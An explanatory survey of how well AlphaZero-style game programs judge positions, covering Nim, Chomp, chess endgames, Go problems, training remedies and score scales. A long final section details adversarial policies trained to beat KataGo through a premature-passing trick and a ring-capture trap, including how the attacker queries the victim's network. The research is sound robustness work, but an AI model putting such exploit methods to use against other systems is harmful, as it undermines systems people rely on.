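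| Piles | Possible positions | Value head correct | Score for calling every position won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% | 93.6% |

The last column follows from Nim's rule. In the five-pile game, for example, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the fifth pile makes the position lost for the player to move, whatever the first four piles contain. A function that rated every position as won would therefore be right nine times in ten.

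Zhou and Riis describe the seven-pile result as no better than random guessing. But only 6 to 10 per cent of all positions are lost for the player to move, so a function that called every position won would be right on 90 to 94 per cent of positions drawn evenly from the whole game. This also makes the 90 per cent on five piles less impressive. The training distribution may explain why the network did not learn even this simple function. When good players play Nim, won and lost positions alternate, so calling every position won would fail on about half of the training examples.

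Meanwhile, the programs' Elo ratings against their own earlier versions rose. With seven piles, the rating stopped rising after about 420 rounds of training, but it gave no indication that the value head could not distinguish won positions from lost ones.

Search did not always help either. With piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven matches from the last pile. The policy head gave a probability of 97.4 per cent to taking eight, which loses. The value head correctly rated the position after taking eight as lost, but only about nine of the search's more than four million look-ahead steps went to the winning move.

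Zhou and Riis blame the difficulty that neural networks have with parity (whether a number is odd or even). In one control experiment on five piles, they replaced the network with lookup tables. The table of moves became about twice as accurate as the policy head, which supports their explanation for the choice of moves. But the table of values reached only about 80 per cent accuracy, so the experiment does not show that the network limited the evaluation. In another control, each player could take matches only from their own piles, and the program learned the best strategy within ten rounds. That version doesn't involve parity, but it is also much easier, since the best move is always to take one match.

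### Perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) reports a similar test on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, two players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. The player who takes the top left square loses. The researchers compared each move of their AlphaZero-style program with a solver's best moves, both in full games against itself and in positions reached by random moves.

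They also tried extra supervision by adding a loss term that rewards the policy head for giving high probabilities to the solver's best moves. They did not change the search or the training of the value head. The table shows how often the program chose one of the solver's best moves.

| Game | Full games, ordinary training | Full games, extra supervision | Random positions, ordinary training | Random positions, extra supervision |
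|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 58.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 100% | 40.0% | 82.9% |

With ordinary training, all 60 full games in each row contained mistakes. With extra supervision, all 60 games of 10×11 Chomp were perfect, yet the same program missed the best move in 6 of 35 random positions. In Zhou and Riis's terms, it played like a champion but was not an expert. Kong and colleagues suggest that perfect play kept the program away from the positions where it was weak. Showing the network the last three positions instead of only the last one did not help in Chomp.

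On square Chomp boards, the ordinary program played perfectly in the example games. The first player has a simple winning plan on these boards. They take the square diagonally next to the top left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length. They then answer each of the opponent's moves in the row with the same move in the column, and vice versa. No such plan exists for the rectangular boards.

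Kong and colleagues scored moves rather than values, but one of their counts is directly relevant to the value head. In the Connect Four games with ordinary training, there were 814 positions where the player to move would lose against perfect play. That player still won 117 of them (14 per cent) because the opponent later made a mistake. Training on such games teaches the value head that these positions are good, which matches the self-play results but not the minimax value. Extra supervision didn't reduce the share, which was 17 per cent.

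The runs were short, with 7,000 games of self-play for Chomp and 14,000 for Connect Four, so longer training might well close much of the gap. The Connect Four solver also scores quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones, so some moves counted as mistakes may not have changed the result.

### Chess endings

Endgame tablebases list the correct result and the best moves for every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used them in *On the Road to Perfection?* to test a far more thoroughly trained program, Leela Chess Zero. It is open source and based on AlphaZero's design, and volunteers train it through self-play. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The table gives some results for four-piece endings.

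| Ending | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 look-ahead steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |

The highest of these error rates is only 0.44 per cent without search and 0.009 per cent with it. With three pieces on the board, the same amount of search removed every mistake. Long self-play training can evidently produce near-expert play in simple endings, although chess players don't aim for most of these positions.

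The remaining mistakes were more frequent in rarer kinds of position. With queen against rook, 3.4 per cent of the positions were draws, and the network without search went wrong in 2 per cent of those, compared with 0.15 per cent of the wins. When Haque and colleagues sorted positions by the number of moves to checkmate, the network also made more mistakes at the less common distances. This fits the idea that a network learns common situations best, but they counted positions in the tablebase, where the frequencies may differ from those in Leela's training games.

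Some of the mistakes came from the value head. In one position, it gave 0.91 to a king move that only draws and 0.85 to a king move that wins, on a scale where a draw is 0 and a win is 1. The search needed about 12,000 steps to overcome this error. In another position, the policy head gave the highest probability to the winning pawn move, but searches of up to 1,600 steps switched to a drawing move that the value head overrated. A short search can therefore make a decision worse when it relies on a wrong evaluation.

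In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) extended the comparison to a sample of five-piece endings. Across all the endings, Leela without search made mistakes in 1.32 per cent of won positions and 1.07 per cent of drawn ones, compared with 1.47 and 1.67 per cent for Stockfish, the leading conventional chess engine. Leela did worst with bishop and knight against a pawn, where it failed to keep the win in 3.4 per cent of won positions. The overall rates are not directly comparable with those of Haque and colleagues, who used a different network and different endings.

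Failures can be larger when more pieces are on the board. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela's policy head ranked another move higher, and the program had still not found the mate after searching more than a million positions. A conventional alpha-beta search would typically find it almost at once.

### Rare shapes in Go

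Life-and-death problems offer a similar test in Go. The player has to save or capture a group of stones in one part of the board, and a solver can sometimes prove the answer. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines seven problems that the researchers' programs had solved. The programs' network had played 2.5 million games against itself, starting from almost 3,000 problems in a different book.

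Three of the seven problems involve a manoeuvre called *ishinoshita*, or "under the stones", in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then plays on the empty points left behind to capture some of the opponent's stones in return. In two of these three, the network gave the losing side a value of 0.99, close to certain victory. Search eventually corrected the error. In one case the value for the losing side fell from 0.99 to −0.95, but the proof took about 23,000 positions with the faster solver and 251,000 with the slower one.

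Shih and colleagues suggest that such patterns were too rare in the training games, but they did not count them. The network was much smaller than KataGo's and specialised in these problems. An expert had picked the seven examples partly because they were unusual. The examples show that a value near certainty can be completely wrong, but not how often this happens in ordinary games.

### Starting self-play somewhere else

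If errors collect in positions that self-play rarely reaches, a developer can start some of the training games there. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, do this with a method called Go-Exploit. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with exploiting an opponent. It changes AlphaZero's training as follows:

1. The program keeps an archive of positions. In some versions these come from earlier self-play games, and in others they also include positions that came up only during search.
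2. A new game begins from the normal starting position with a fixed probability. Otherwise it begins from a random position in the archive.
3. The program plays the rest of the game against itself as usual, with some randomness in the first few moves after the new starting point.
4. The value head learns from the result, and new positions enter the archive.

AlphaZero chooses its moves at random only near the start of a game, so the later stages of its games have little variety. Go-Exploit adds variety at every stage. Its games are also shorter, which gives the value head more independent results to learn from. In 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit finished more than 147 games per training step, compared with about 75 for AlphaZero.

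Trudeau and Bowling then let each program play from the normal starting position and compared its estimates with the results. In 9×9 Go, AlphaZero's average squared error was 0.293, while the four versions of Go-Exploit had errors between 0.214 and 0.241. The gap was similar for positions that appeared only in the search. By the end of training, Go-Exploit won 64 to 67 per cent of its games against AlphaZero. It also had lower errors in Connect Four, where it won 59 to 64 per cent.

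Go-Exploit did better even on games from the normal start, the only kind AlphaZero had trained on. But each program's errors were calculated from games against itself, so they measure how sound the self-play value is, not how far it is from perfect play. In 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit improved much faster against a conventional search program that neither had trained against, but AlphaZero had nearly caught up by the end.

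In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of starting positions matters for chess problems that people had collected because they mislead computers. One set contains long tactical puzzles, and the other contains fortresses, in which a side with far less material can hold a draw because the opponent cannot break through. Many of the fortresses are variations on a design by the physicist Roger Penrose. In one, AlphaZero's value head predicted a win for White, but the correct result was a draw.

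| Where the self-play games could start | Tactical puzzles solved | Fortress puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Normal starting position only | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Also the puzzle positions themselves | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Also other puzzles from the same set | Not tested | 88.24% |
| Also one Penrose design, with the test on another | Not tested | 11.76% |

The program never saw a solution, so its failure in the first row came from a lack of practice, not from a network that could not represent the answers. The practice helped only with similar puzzles, so a developer who uses this remedy has to know roughly which positions the program misjudges.

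### A team of different players

A developer who does not know where the errors are can try to make them less uniform. Zahavy and colleagues trained ten chess players inside one network, with an extra input that selects the player. Player 0 tries only to win. The other nine also receive a reward for putting their pieces on different squares from the most similar teammate:

$$r_i(s,a)=\left(1-\left(\frac{\lVert\psi^i-\psi^j\rVert}{\ell_0}\right)^{3}\right)\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi^i-\psi^j)$$

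Here $\phi(s,a)$ describes where the pieces stand after move $a$, $\psi^i$ is the average of these descriptions over player $i$'s games, and $j$ is the nearest teammate. The reward pushes the two players' styles apart when they are closer than the chosen distance $\ell_0$. Beyond that distance, it changes sign and pulls them back together, which keeps the players from becoming so unusual that they play badly.

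The players had different habits. One preferred to develop a bishop on the long diagonal, for example, and they castled at different times. To choose a move, every player runs its own search, and a fixed rule then picks which player's move to play. The simplest rule picks the player with the highest value, but this favours the player that most overestimates its position. Zahavy and colleagues mostly used a rule that picks the player with the lowest value among those close to the highest.

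The team solved significantly more problems than AlphaZero across five puzzle sets, this time without training on the puzzles. In matches against AlphaZero, it was 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to a score of 57 per cent. The best single player gained 30 points. More elaborate ways of matching the players against one another in training added little, perhaps because strength in chess is mostly transitive. AlphaZero is a close relative of the team, so the Elo gain is weaker evidence about unfamiliar opponents than the puzzle results are.

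### What a score of +1.00 means

The score a program shows its users is a forecast for a certain kind of game, and Stockfish's definition of that kind is unusually explicit. Since version 15.1, released in 2022, a score of +1.00 has meant that Stockfish would win half its games from that position against an equally strong copy of itself. Before that, the scale was tied to the value of a pawn.

The developers fit a curve to the results of test games between versions of the engine, at a fast time limit of one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds per move. If $x$ is the engine's internal score, the chance of winning is

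$$W(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(a-x)/b}}$$

The chance of losing is $W(-x)$, and the rest are draws. The number $a$ is the internal score at which the engine wins half its games, and $b$ sets how gradually the chance of winning changes with the score. Both depend on the stage of the game. The displayed score is $x/a$.

If $b$ is a fifth of $a$, a displayed score of 0.5 corresponds to a winning chance of 8 per cent, 1.0 to 50 per cent and 1.5 to 92 per cent. The curve is this steep because strong engines rarely throw away an advantage or lose a position they can hold. Two beginners would need a different curve. Either of them might well win from a position with a score of 1.5, because one blunder can outweigh the whole advantage. If only one player is a beginner, the curve also has to shift towards the stronger side. The best moves under perfect play remain the same, but the winning chance for a given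 score changes.

### Telling the program that the players are unequal

KataGo can take one kind of inequality into account. In some of its training games, one side gets up to eight times as many playouts per move as the other. The network receives the size of this advantage as an input, measured in doublings:

$$d=\log_2\frac{N_{\text{own}}}{N_{\text{opponent}}}$$

With $d = 0$, KataGo estimates the result between equal copies. With $d = 3$, it estimates the result when its own side searches eight times as much as its opponent. The correct estimate for a position can therefore depend on $d$.

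The setting is useful in handicap games, in which the weaker player, Black, starts with extra stones on the board. An evaluation that assumed equal copies would rate almost all of White's moves as nearly hopeless, with little difference between them. When the setting assumes that White searches more than Black, moves that keep the game complicated rate higher because they give Black more chances to make mistakes. But the assumed opponent is still KataGo with less search. A human professional makes different mistakes, and changing the number of doublings may not reproduce them.

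*Minibal* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) shows how an evaluation learned from self-play behaves when the gap in strength is large. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave wanted strong programs to give weaker players a close game. Their better method chooses the move with the smallest advantage among those it rates as winning, or the one with the smallest disadvantage if it rates none as winning. It assumes that the opponent will play the best replies according to the program's own evaluation.

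A test in seven board games, including chess and draughts, matched 20 strong evaluation functions against 20 weak ones. With 20 seconds per move, ordinary search won 95 per cent of the games. The balancing method won 21 per cent, drew 54 per cent and lost 24 per cent, so the results were nearly even on average.

The games were less balanced against a much weaker opponent, a basic Monte Carlo search with no evaluation function. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, the method averaged 0.38 at 20 seconds per move. Its average came close to zero only when Cohen-Solal and Cazenave cut the program's thinking time to one second.

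Cohen-Solal and Cazenave argue that evaluations become less reliable as the gap in strength grows, because games against very weak players lead to positions that self-play seldom produces. They did not test this by comparing estimates with correct values. An evaluation could also be right about the position but predict the result badly because a weak opponent will make more mistakes later. Having two strong copies finish the games from the same positions could separate these causes. If the copies' results matched the estimates, the evaluation would be accurate for equal players, and the only error would be the assumption that the opponent is equally strong.

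### Two stones against KataGo

A match in July 2026 shows the difference between judging a position and forecasting a result. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, one of the strongest Go players in the world, played KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He lost the first game and then won two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. At the start of the third game, the AI estimate put his winning chance at about 99 per cent.

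That estimate describes what would happen if strong copies of a program played on from the position. Two extra stones are worth many points, and such copies seldom lose enough points to give up that lead. The estimate does not account for a human playing Black.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Black starts with a lead of $L$ points and then loses some points through mistakes, as does White. Let $m$ be the average number of points that Black loses beyond what White loses, and let $s$ be the typical variation from game to game. If the variation follows a bell curve, Black's chance of winning is

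$$P(\text{Black wins})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{L-m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numbers in the table are made up, with a lead of 14 points in every row.

| Black's side, against a strong program | Extra points lost, $m$ | Variation, $s$ | Black's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the program | 0 | 6 | 99% |
| A top professional | 10 | 10 | 66% |
| An amateur | 60 | 20 | 1% |

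All three start from the same position, and the program is right that Black is ahead. Estimating a human's chance of winning from that lead would require results from many games between similar players and the program, with the same thinking time and hardware, because both affect how many points each side loses.

Three games are too few to estimate Shin's real chance of winning. If his chance had been 99 per cent in each game, he would have lost at least one of the three in about 3 per cent of such matches. A chance of two thirds would make two wins and one loss 15 times as likely as a chance of 99 per cent would, but many other values fit the score about as well. The main reason not to read the 99 per cent as Shin's own chance is how the program calculates it, and that reason would still apply if he had won all three games.

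The two wins don't show that Shin could beat KataGo without a handicap, because the handicap let him lose more points than the program and still finish ahead. They also aren't evidence of a blind spot in its evaluation. Deliberate exploits in Go are different because they work without a handicap and rely on the program misjudging the position.

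## Why do superhuman Go programs lose to weak players who use one trick?

AlphaGo lost one game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, after misjudging a fight in the middle of the board. It had not calculated Lee's 78th move, and it then made a string of elementary mistakes (羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, posted online that AlphaGo had gone wrong at move 79. Its value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent at that point, and the estimate fell sharply only at about move 87.

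That network had learned from games AlphaGo played against itself. But one game is not enough to tell whether an opponent could have caused the same error again, and DeepMind never released the program for others to try. Researchers have since trained programs whose only purpose is to beat one particular Go program.

### Training against a fixed opponent

Once a program stops learning, developers can train another program against it for as long as they like. Researchers call the fixed program the victim and the attacker the adversary. The adversary is trained to find a best response to the victim, so its results set a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

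In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues trained adversaries against programs with AlphaZero's design. They first checked their method in seven small games where a computer can calculate the exact best response. Against imperfect players in those games, the adversary achieved between 94.9 and 99.9 per cent of the greatest possible gain.

Researchers attacked two versions of AlphaZero in Go. One version's value head learned from the final results of games, as usual, while the other's learned from the program's own estimates 25 steps later. The second version won about 77 per cent of the games between the two, but the adversary beat it in roughly 40 per cent of games and beat the ordinary version in only 20 per cent. A developer who chose between them by direct matches would have picked the version more vulnerable to this attack.

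The adversary did much better when it trained first against an AlphaZero that looked only one step ahead, then against versions with more and more search, up to the full 800 steps per move. Timbers and colleagues report a win rate of around 90 per cent with this training. Wang and colleagues break down their results by amount of search, giving 90 per cent against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent at 800 visits.

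DeepMind's replica of AlphaZero is not public, and there are no recorded games between it and humans or KataGo, so Wang and colleagues used chains of other programs to estimate its strength when run at 800 visits. Their estimates ranged from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly above the best human. This left open whether a clearly superhuman program would have the same problem.

### A search that asks the victim for its replies

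Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They used its strongest network at the time. They estimated that this network plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human with about 128 or more visits per move.

The adversary has the same kind of network as KataGo, but a smaller one that needs about 48 times less computation per position. It starts with random weights and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself. It learns only from positions where it was its turn to move, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo.

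The search also had to change. If it predicted replies with the adversary's own policy head, as in self-play, it would expect KataGo to answer as the adversary itself would. Wang and colleagues therefore let the search consult the victim's network. From a position $x$, it continues as follows:

$$\text{next move}=\begin{cases}\text{the move with the highest PUCT value} & \text{if the adversary is to move}\\[2pt] \text{a random draw from }\mathbf{p}_{\text{victim}}(x) & \text{if the victim is to move}\end{cases}$$

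Here $\mathbf{p}_{\text{victim}}(x)$ is the list of move probabilities from KataGo's policy head for the position. The adversary needs a copy of KataGo that it can query, but it has no access to the network's weights. During the game, it can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

This models KataGo very accurately when it plays without search but underestimates it when it searches. The adversary could instead run the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns, but with 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, a single move could then take about 2.5 million evaluations.

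An adversary with random weights would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little about winning, so it trained first against older, weaker KataGo networks. Whenever it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network. In the longer of the two main runs, KataGo also began to search once the adversary could beat the latest network playing without search. The adversary then needed to win 75 per cent of its games to advance, and KataGo's search roughly doubled at each stage until it reached 131,072 visits per move.

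### Passing too early

The first successful adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends. Players may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules used here, each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection that only their stones surround.

In these games, KataGo controls most of the board. The adversary holds one corner and has stones scattered across the rest that KataGo could capture. Instead, KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Because the scattered stones are still on the board, the empty areas around them count for neither side, and the adversary's corner is enough to win.

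The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games in this way against KataGo without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

KataGo's evaluation was badly wrong. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost in 247. After its final move, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent in every game. The network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86. The adversary's value head predicted that the adversary would win 98.6 per cent of the games, and it won 98.8 per cent. A much smaller network could therefore learn to judge these positions once it had trained on them.

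Some people objected that KataGo lost only on a technicality. When humans finish a game, they agree on which stones could not have escaped capture and remove them before counting. If they disagree, they play on. Under that custom, KataGo would have won these games easily, and passing would have been sensible.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Its training games used several rule sets, and this one was at least as common as any other. The network also receives the current rules as an input, and the researchers had switched off the optional features that make KataGo behave more like a human at the end of a game. The value head was supposed to predict the result under these rules, and it failed. But the objection limits what the exploit shows about KataGo's skill at Go, because the position on the board was overwhelmingly in its favour.

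A little search also removes the problem. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to about 15 per cent, though it was 88 per cent when the adversary simulated KataGo's search in full. At 32 visits, the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo. Search helps because it only has to try one pass by each player to reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the exact score.

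Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside territory that was certain to remain its own. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, which confirms that it had been winning by the passing trick. The patched program was nearly as strong as the original, winning 46 per cent of its games against it. But the patch also forced it to move when it should have passed, in standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to exploit this.

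### Capturing a ring of stones

The researchers repeated the attack against the patched KataGo, and the new adversary won by capturing stones. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty, and then removes the group from the board.

A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group without two eyes has to connect to a safe group or capture some of the stones around it. When two players are trying to capture each other's groups, the number of liberties often decides which group survives. A player who overestimates a group's liberties may therefore play elsewhere when the group needs help.

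The adversary uses these rules in four steps:

1. It places a small group in an area where KataGo is strong. The group looks dead, meaning that it apparently cannot avoid capture.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and KataGo's surrounding stones link up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside, so that the ring lies between two sets of enemy stones.
4. It fills the ring's liberties and captures the whole ring.

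In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo estimated its winning chance at above 90 per cent before move 10, because the adversary's opening was poor. The adversary began the small inner group at move 20 and started to surround KataGo's stones at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think even a player with only a few months' experience might have found such a move.

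KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of a game like this. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the ring. In some games the estimate swung wildly between winning and losing before it settled. The adversary's own estimates changed more slowly and were less extreme.

The table shows how often the adversary won with 600 visits per move of its own.

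| Version of KataGo | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are uncertain by more than ten percentage points because each comes from only 50 games. But even the lowest plausible value is remarkably high against a program that strong. With 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

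The scoring objection does not apply here, because captured stones leave the board under any rules. The margins are also large. In eight sample games against KataGo with 10 million visits, listed on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost two by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives up most of the board for one capture, so it loses heavily when the capture fails.

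This exploit took far more computation to find than the first one. Training the adversary took about 2,223 V100 days, or 14 per cent of the computation used for KataGo, although an earlier version trained with 7.6 per cent won 94 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits. The adversary played about a million training games, compared with 57 million for KataGo. Much of the computation went to the victim's search in the later stages of training.

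The adversary learned to target rings gradually. After about 220 million training steps, it was capturing large groups of many shapes, most of them not rings. These attacks worked against KataGo without search but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps the adversary relied mainly on rings, but it did not begin to win consistently against strong search until near 500 million.

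As the adversary improved against the latest KataGo, it did worse against one of KataGo's earliest and weakest networks. This early network often made unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save the group. Wang and colleagues' Go expert found no sign that it recognized the trap any better than the latest KataGo did.

### Counting liberties around a loop

In comments on the forum LessWrong, KataGo's developer, Wu, suggests that rings cause trouble because KataGo's network was convolutional. In each layer, every point of the board combines information only from itself and its immediate neighbours. To count a large group's liberties, the network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone over many layers.

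A simplified version of this shows where it can fail. Let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and let $m_i$ be the count that reaches this stone from one side. The stone adds its own liberties and passes on

$$m_{i+1}=m_i+\ell_i$$

If the stones form a line, a running count of liberties starts at zero at one end and is correct when it reaches the other. Branches cause no difficulty, since their totals can be added together. But a ring has no end where the count could start or stop, so a ring with $L$ liberties has a count of $kL$ after $k$ laps. After two or three laps, a ring with four liberties, which is in serious danger, could look like a much safer group with eight or twelve.

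To count correctly, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted. Wu argues that this is harder to learn and uses more of the network's capacity, while the simple method works in more than 99.9 per cent of games. Large rings that are not already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, and in high-level professional play a notable case comes up only every few years. The adversary builds a ring or something very close to one in nearly every game, so the mismatch factor from the error bound is roughly 1,000 or more.

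Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, don't cause this problem because a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape and such rings are extremely common in training. The adversary's results on smaller boards are consistent with this explanation, since it built its ring and won only on boards of at least 12×12.

One participant in the forum discussion doubted that miscounted liberties could fully explain the failure, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that the error depends on the ring of surrounding stones. When a misjudged position is edited so that these stones no longer link up, KataGo evaluates it correctly, even though the inner group is still surrounded. It doesn't matter whether most of the liberties are inside or outside the ring. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that a convolutional network and too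 few examples are together the main reason for the failure, even if some details are wrong.

Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the error inside the network by comparing pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. One position contained a closed ring and the other a broken one, but the best move and the safety of every group were the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

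The researchers then compared the activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next. The activations in a pair were fairly similar up to layer 25. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels, which are separate maps of the board, differed across the entire board. The same channels showed nothing unusual in a control pair where both rings were already broken. They also stood out when the researchers compared this network with a later one trained on positions with rings.

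These results support the part of Wu's account about rings. The network responds to whether the ring is closed, even when this does not affect the game. The results do not show that it counts liberties, let alone counts them twice. Wang and colleagues also caution that the error may begin in an earlier layer and only become most visible at layer 26. Wu's account is still the most specific explanation available.

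### Why more search is not enough

With any practical amount of search, KataGo relies on the same network to choose which lines to explore and to judge the positions where they stop. If the network misjudges ring-shaped groups, KataGo is likely to neglect the line that would reveal the danger and to misjudge the positions along the way. Unlimited search would avoid this problem because it would follow every line to the end of the game, without needing the value head.

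Suppose KataGo's ring is one move away from being lost. The value head rates KataGo's winning chance at 99 per cent whether or not it defends the ring, so defending appears to gain nothing. The estimate falls only in lines that continue until the ring is captured or nearly captured. Until the search reaches those lines, thousands of extra visits just add more evaluations near 99 per cent.

Averaging the evaluations does not help here, because every evaluation of a position with the ring still on the board contains the same error in KataGo's favour.

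The number of visits the search needs to find a trap grows quickly with the trap's length. When all moves look equally good, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. If, to take a made-up figure, the policy head gives each of the attacker's necessary moves a probability of 1 per cent because the moves look pointless, each one gets only about 1 per cent of the visits to the position before it.

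| Attacking moves needed | Share of visits that see the capture | Expected number in 10 million visits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 |

Once the search has reached the capture a few times, it explores that line more often and the estimate begins to fall. More search therefore helps, but in this example each additional attacking move multiplies the search needed to first find the capture by 100.

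Wang and colleagues measured the benefit of more search in ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. Each position was its last chance to win. KataGo found a winning move in two of the ten with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000. A Go expert on the team had chosen positions with clearly right and wrong moves, and the games were against an earlier adversary that had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits.

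The fully trained adversary's traps took more moves to play out. In 25 games that the earlier adversary won against KataGo with little search, it captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 games that the fully trained adversary won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves, or about one more move for each player. The expert also found these positions more complex. Training against a victim that searched had apparently taught the adversary to set up captures too many moves ahead for the search to find.

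Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move. They gave it a billion visits to find the winning move, around 100 times as many as computer tournaments typically allow. It chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary needs little search. It did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and more may have made it worse. The expert examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in all of them it had still built a ring or something close to one. In four, it could have captured the ring but did not, partly because it used only the policy head to predict KataGo's replies and so failed to predict that KataGo would defend.

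### Other programs and human players

A weakness matters more if many programs share it than if it is limited to one set of weights, so Wang and colleagues ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). Even the best humans almost never beat these programs, but the adversary's win rates were still far below those against KataGo.

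The other programs also misjudge rings, despite the low rates. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, on positions with rings, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. All of these programs had convolutional networks trained in AlphaZero's style. The adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict replies, so it was often wrong about what Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would do. An adversary trained directly against one of these programs would probably do much better.

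Humans can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's co-authors, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, the strongest then available on the online server KGS. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used rings to beat several leading programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

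Pelrine even won after giving the KGS program nine handicap stones. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional given nine stones would beat practically any opponent, human or computer. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo with sound play in July 2026.

In a livestream in August 2026, a similar method was described by Ke Jie, a Chinese player with eight world titles who lost all three games of his 2017 match against AlphaGo. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026) reports him saying that the best Go programs can now be beaten by "playing dumb". The player makes chaotic moves, the program follows along, and its position slowly collapses. Ke said this can work even when the program starts with nine extra stones. He also said people first used a very weak program to beat a strong one and then found that humans could do the same, which closely matches the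 history of the ring attack.

Ke also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 if he had known about this weakness. That is plausible, since AlphaGo, like KataGo, combined a convolutional network with search, but nobody can test it. The report of his remarks does not mention any recent games or current programs he has beaten, so it is unclear how well the method works against the latest versions of KataGo, which its developers have trained on rings.

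Chaotic play alone is not enough to reliably beat KataGo when it searches ahead. Wang and colleagues also tested simple scripted players, including one that chose legal moves at random and one that played at random around the edge of the board. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to both. But none of the scripts worked well once KataGo looked even four steps ahead, and almost none worked against the patched version. The ring attack follows a definite plan, though it looks chaotic to someone who does not know its purpose. A human who uses it also has to avoid losing too much elsewhere on the board. Pelrine and Ke are both strong players, so their accounts do not show that a beginner could do the same.

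### An adversary that beginners can beat

Apart from this one trick, however, the adversary program plays like a beginner. One of the paper's co-authors, a novice at Go, played it twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The same co-author also easily beat the earlier adversary that relied on passing. When the researchers put the ring adversary on KGS for a month, it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

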